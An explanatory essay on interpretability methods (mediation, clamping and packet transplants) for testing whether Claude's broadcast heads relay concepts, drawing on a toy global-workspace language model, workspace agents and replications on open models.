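Ablating the broadcast heads could stop Claude from reporting injected thoughts either because the heads no longer relay the concept or because they also carried something else the report needs. To tell which, researchers have to change the relayed content while leaving the heads running.

### Mediation and clamping

A mediator is an intermediate step through which a cause produces its effect. Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure and also prevents strokes. If doctors gave the drug but kept patients' blood pressure at its old level by other means, any remaining protection would have to come by another route. In a neural network, researchers can do this exactly. They record the mediator's value in an undisturbed run, then introduce the cause in a second run while resetting the mediator to the recorded value. The part that passes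 through the mediator is

mediated effect = total effect − effect with the mediator held fixed

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* calls this "clamping" and applies it to concepts. The part of a concept's vector outside the J-space had a small effect on Claude's reports, perhaps because later layers wrote the concept back into the J-space. When the researchers held the concept's J-lens coordinates at their normal values at every position and layer, that effect fell to zero in the test where Claude named an item it had silently chosen, and nearly to zero in the injected-thought test.

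These two results are hard to interpret because the clamped concept is also the answer. Near the output, the J-lens vector for "lightning" is close to the direction that makes Claude say "lightning". If the clamp covers those layers, it would block the answer regardless of the route the concept took.

A third experiment largely avoids this problem by clamping an unstated middle step instead. Gurnee and colleagues used 90 questions, such as one that requires Claude to think of China without naming it. They estimated a vector for each middle step by averaging Claude's activations on prompts that hinted at it in different ways and asked different things about it. The J-space part of the vector, built from 25 J-lens vectors, typically accounted for 10–15% of the variance. Replacing that part with the J-space part for another concept changed the answer to match the new concept in 61% of trials.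 Replacing the remainder did so in 28% of trials, and in 6% with the clamp applied.

About four fifths of the remainder's effect therefore passed through the J-space. The clamp covered all 25 vectors, so it could still have blocked some answers directly if, for example, "Beijing" was among the vectors for China. But unlike zero ablation, a clamp changes nothing in an undisturbed run, because it writes back the values already there.

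### The same test for the broadcast heads

The published account of the head ablation does not include a test of whether the lost behaviour depended on the relayed content, but one would be simple to design. At each position, researchers could split the broadcast heads' output into a J-space part and a remainder, and let only one through. The table gives the expected report scores, based on the measured scores of 0.54 with the heads on and 0.09 with them off.

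| What the heads pass on | Reports need only the concepts | Reports need only the remainder | Reports need both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| J-space part only | Near 0.54 | Near 0.09 | Near 0.09 |
| Remainder only | Near 0.09 | Near 0.54 | Near 0.09 |
| Nothing | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

A score of 0.45 with only the J-space part would mean that this part restored 80% of the loss, since (0.45 − 0.09) ÷ (0.54 − 0.09) = 0.8. Removing the J-space part and seeing reports fail would not show that reports need only the concepts, because they would also fail if they needed both parts.

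The split could give misleading results. A concept with no single-token name has no J-lens vector of its own, so some relayed concepts would end up in the remainder. The remainder is also probably much larger than the J-space part, so a fair comparison would include a version of the remainder scaled down to match. Since an injected J-lens vector lies in the J-space from the start, researchers should also repeat the test with concepts that Claude forms while reading.

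### A language model with a built-in broadcast

Even if the J-space part restored the reports, this would not show what later layers do with the concept. He and Wu (2026) study that question in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, using AFGW (Access-First Global Workspace), a small language model with 6.9 million parameters whose parts can communicate only through a workspace.

Each input describes a world of four objects, four people and four locations, in sentences such as "The holder of football is Jeff" and "Jeff is in the room." AFGW has four modules. One reads only the records of who holds what, and another only the records of where people are. The other two have no records and only compete for the workspace.

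A local question, such as "Where is Jeff?", needs one kind of record, while a composition question, such as "Where is the football?", needs both. The location module has to answer the football question, but only the holder module records that Jeff has the football. In He and Wu's terms, the module that answers is the receiver and the module with the missing fact is the source.

AFGW takes four rounds to produce each token. In every round, the two reading modules look something up in their records, and all four modules write a vector called a packet. The packets compete, and the workspace sends every module the same weighted mixture:

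broadcast(r+1) = Σ π(e, r) · packet(e, r), summed over modules e

The model learns the weights π(e, r) and can assign some of the weight to an empty option that contributes zero. The broadcast then influences what each module looks up in the next round. The part of AFGW that produces words cannot read the workspace directly, so a broadcast affects the answer only through the receiver. He and Wu trained the model on final answers alone, without specifying what the packets should contain.

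Their protocol has four tests, which they call rungs. The tests examine whether the model needs the broadcast, whether the receiver uses the broadcast's content or merely forwards it, how the content acts inside the receiver, and whether one packet can serve several receivers.

### Composition and local questions with the workspace off

He and Wu first set every broadcast to zero. They tested four main models, each on a fixed set of 512 composition questions and another of 512 local questions. Across the four models, correct answers to the composition questions fell from 2,006 of 2,048 to 488, while correct answers to the local questions fell only from 2,027 to 2,011.

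With the workspace off, the receiver has only the question and its own records. He and Wu calculated a memory-only reference, the score an ideal guesser could reach with that information. It is 271.0 correct answers out of 512 for two of the models and 238.0 for the other two, which were trained and tested on different data. The models got between 108 and 137 correct, close to the 128 expected from guessing at random among four options.

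The reference shows how much of the damage comes from missing information. One model fell from 490 correct answers to 137, a loss of 353. An ideal guesser would have lost 219, so the receiver's own records could have supported the other 134 answers. He and Wu conclude that the models learned to depend on the workspace more than the architecture required. To calculate such a reference for Claude, we would need to know what other information reaches the answer when the broadcast heads are off.

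The extra loss might instead come from using zero as the replacement. To check this, He and Wu took four more models with less training and replaced the broadcast with zero, a mean broadcast, or one resampled from another world. The table shows the number of correct answers to 512 composition questions. Resampled scores are averages over three draws.

| Broadcast | Model A1 | Model A2 | Model B1 | Model B2 |
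|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left on | 332 | 332 | 360 | 404 |
| Replaced with zero | 117 | 120 | 129 | 140 |
| Replaced with a mean | 115 | 120 | 131 | 118 |
| Resampled | 114 | 108 | 120 | 114 |
| Ideal guesser (memory-only reference) | 271 | 271 | 238 | 238 |

All three replacements leave the models far below the reference, so the result does not depend on using zero.

### Why resampling harmed local questions

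The choice of ablation method mattered more for local questions. Zero and mean ablation changed the number of correct answers by between −14 and +17, whereas resampling reduced it by between 8 and 76. The only explanation He and Wu give is that resampling inserts a broadcast from another input.

AFGW's design suggests how a foreign broadcast does harm. The receiver can answer a local question from its own records, but the broadcast still influences which record it looks up. A broadcast from another world can carry a particular name and steer the lookup to the wrong record. A mean over many worlds doesn't single out any one name. Zero is a normal input for the modules, because the workspace starts at zero for every token.

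Resampling harms local questions through what Li and Janson call spoofing, since these questions need nothing from the workspace that an ablation could delete. In GPT-2 small, by contrast, Li and Janson found that zero ablation did the most damage of the three standard replacements. The safest replacement therefore depends on what a model was exposed to in training. Nothing in Claude's design makes zero a normal output for a broadcast head, so some of the 5% of changed predictions could come from the zeros themselves.

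### Forwarding an answer or using a message

AFGW's failure on composition questions is consistent with two accounts, because cutting the channel ruins the answer in both. The source might send the name "Jeff", which the receiver looks up in its own records. He and Wu call this recombination, and it is what global workspace theory describes. Or the source might already have worked out the location and sent the finished answer, which they call relay.

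To separate them, they move a packet from one input, the donor, into a run on another, the recipient. In the recipient's world, the football is with Jeff, who is in the room, and Bill is in the hospital. In the donor's world, Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. The answer after the transplant shows how the receiver treated the packet:

- "Room" means that the receiver ignored it.
- "Kitchen" means that it forwarded the donor's answer.
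- "Hospital" means that it took Bill's name from the packet and found Bill in its own records.

The main models gave the third kind of answer in 1,990 of 2,048 cases, compared with 9 without the transplant. They gave the donor's answer in 20 cases and kept the recipient's in 15. He and Wu also tried the method on four small networks they had built either to relay or to recombine, and it identified the right process in all 4,096 cases.

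Ablation could not have made this distinction, as another pair of models shows. They had the same architecture, and in both the source could read all the records. He and Wu trained one with the receiver's records scrambled, so that only the source could work out the answer. Both models answered at least 511 of 512 questions correctly, and both failed with the workspace off. After the transplant, the model trained on scrambled records gave the donor's answer in 511 cases, while the other recombined in all 512. Scrambling the records in only a quarter of the composition examples was enough to produce models that mostly relayed.

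A built-in workspace can also go unused. He and Wu trained two models with competing modules and a broadcast, but let one module read every record. Zeroing the broadcast changed none of the models' 2,048 answers.

The injected-thought test cannot distinguish relay from recombination, because Claude only has to repeat the concept it received. Questions with an unstated middle step provide better evidence of recombination, as when swapping "spider" for "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. The "ant" vector might already contain some of the "6", so Gurnee and colleagues also tried swapping the answer directly. Swaps of the middle step took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swaps of the answer, which suggests that Claude uses the concept before it has computed the answer.

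He and Wu's transplant could be adapted to the broadcast heads. Suppose Claude reads a passage that implies Spain and has to name the country's capital. In a separate run, the passage implies Japan and the question asks for the currency. Researchers would take the heads' outputs just before the answer in the Japan run and insert them at the same point in the Spain run. If Claude then answered "Madrid", it would mean that the inserted outputs did not matter or other routes outweighed them. "Yen" would mean that the heads carried either the finished answer or the question along with the country. "Tokyo" would mean that the heads supplied the country and Claude combined it with the question about the capital.

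### How the content acts inside the receiver

The third rung is a mediation test. In the football example, He and Wu suspected that a transplanted packet works by making the receiver look up Bill instead of Jeff. They kept the transplant in place but restored the receiver's original lookup query, and the original output returned in 2,047 of 2,048 cases. When they instead kept the original broadcast and installed the query that the transplant had produced, they got the transplant's output in 2,047 cases. The changed query was therefore necessary and sufficient for the effect. Random changes of the same size left 93–97% of the effect in place.

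AFGW also reports an experiment much like restoring only the J-space part of the heads' output. Most of each packet is a mixture of word embeddings, and the rest is a separate control block. Transplanting the whole packet produced the recombined answer in 1,990 of 2,048 cases, compared with 1,741 for the word part alone and 41 for the control block alone. The word part was therefore enough for most of the recombined answers, but some needed both parts.

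For the fourth rung, He and Wu trained a version with three receivers, which stored people's locations, colours and access rights. Transplanting a single packet made all three give their own recombined answers in 84% of 1,024 episodes, compared with 3% without the transplant. This tests broadcasting to several receivers, which switching off Claude's broadcast heads does not test.

### A designed channel and heads found in a transformer

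He and Wu built the workspace in AFGW, so they know what it is. It is the only route between modules, every module receives every broadcast, and each question has one known receiver. Gurnee and colleagues had to identify the broadcast heads from their weights, using a lens that captures only some concepts. Those heads write into a residual stream shared with all other components, and they deliver content only where they attend. Other heads may carry the same content, and nobody has listed the components that read it.

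Ablating a workspace is less informative when information can also take a second route. He and Wu added such a route between AFGW's two reading modules and switched the workspace off in half of the training examples. In the two resulting models, zeroing the workspace reduced the number of correct answers by only 22 and 6 out of 512. But transplanting a packet changed 76 and 134 answers to the recombined one, compared with 3 and 2 for random noise of the same size. The models used the workspace but could work without it. The same could be true of ordinary prediction in Claude.

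The transplant does not require an exclusive channel, so He and Wu also tried it on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an ordinary transformer. The model first answered a question with a person's name, then used that name to find a locker code in a table. Replacing the name's activation with one from another input raised the number of recombined answers from 12 to 71 of 128. The transplant worked almost entirely by changing where the model attended in the table. In 70 of the 72 cases where the transplant had changed the output, restoring the original attention weights reversed the change, and installing the altered weights without the transplant reproduced it. Random attention changes of the same size passed both tests in only 2 cases.

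This shows that the method can work in a pretrained model, but He and Wu knew in advance that the name carried the information and that the table was where the model would use it. With Claude's broadcast heads, researchers would first have to find where the content goes.

### Agents with a removable workspace

Phua (2025), in *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, removed the workspace from artificial agents built to have one. The agents see a small grid and learned to choose actions by imitating an expert program. Their workspace has four slots of 16 numbers each, and its contents feed the part of the agent that selects an action. Phua reduced the number of slots and measured how widely information spread through the agent.

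Removing every slot made these measures collapse. The effect of removing only some slots is less clear. Phua's abstract describes a graded decline, while the introduction reports similar results at every capacity above zero. The collapse is unsurprising because the design sends information to the action stage through the workspace. New content goes into the first empty slot, so the experiment does not test competition for entry.

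Phua also built agents with a self-model, a component that monitors the workspace and the agent's intended actions. Removing it left task performance largely intact but destroyed the agents' ability to judge how likely they were to be right. The effect was selective, and because Phua built the component, we know exactly what the lesion removed.

In agents with a workspace but no self-model, broadcasting amplified internal noise and made behaviour fragile. If Claude's broadcast heads behave similarly, an unnatural value in their outputs could spread to many components and disrupt behaviour for reasons unrelated to the missing concept. Restoring only the J-space part of those outputs would help to check this.

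Researchers know what a lesion removes from agents and models like these and which routes remain, so they can check whether a method gives the right answer before applying it to a system they do not understand. Judged this way, ablation is good at showing that a model depends on a channel but poor at showing how the model uses what the channel carries. However, built systems cannot show that Claude is organised the same way, because their designers chose the modules and the channel.

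### Replications on open models

Several independent projects have reproduced parts of the J-lens work on models with public weights. The Hugging Face explainer *J-Space* reproduced readouts, and Nanda's team reproduced several main findings. *JLence* reproduced five of six headline results by its developer's count, all except selectivity.

*JLence* also raises a doubt about how specific the swapped content is. Swapping "France" for "China" in Gemma-2-9b changed answers about France as expected, but it also changed the model's answer about the capital of Germany, raising the probability of "Beijing" to 0.72. The swap seems to have replaced something closer to "European country" than to France alone. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the answer about Germany barely changed.

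*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) gives clearer evidence that particular concepts matter. It compares Qwen with Ouro and Huginn, two models that pass their activations through the same layers repeatedly. Removing the J-lens direction of a concept in the question changed the answer in 28% of cases in Qwen, 29% in Ouro and 39% in Huginn. Removing an unrelated word's direction never changed the answer. In the looped models, a later pass could rebuild a single deleted direction, so removing one direction understates how much the model relies on that part of the computation.

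All of these experiments read or change J-lens directions, and none switches off broadcast heads. A brief search found no independent replication of the head ablation on any open model. Computing power should not be a serious obstacle, because *JLence* calculated the J-lens matrices for Gemma-2-9b in about 20 minutes on a Mac, and selecting the heads then requires only the model's weights. However, a replication would need a model that can reliably report injected concepts while its heads are intact.
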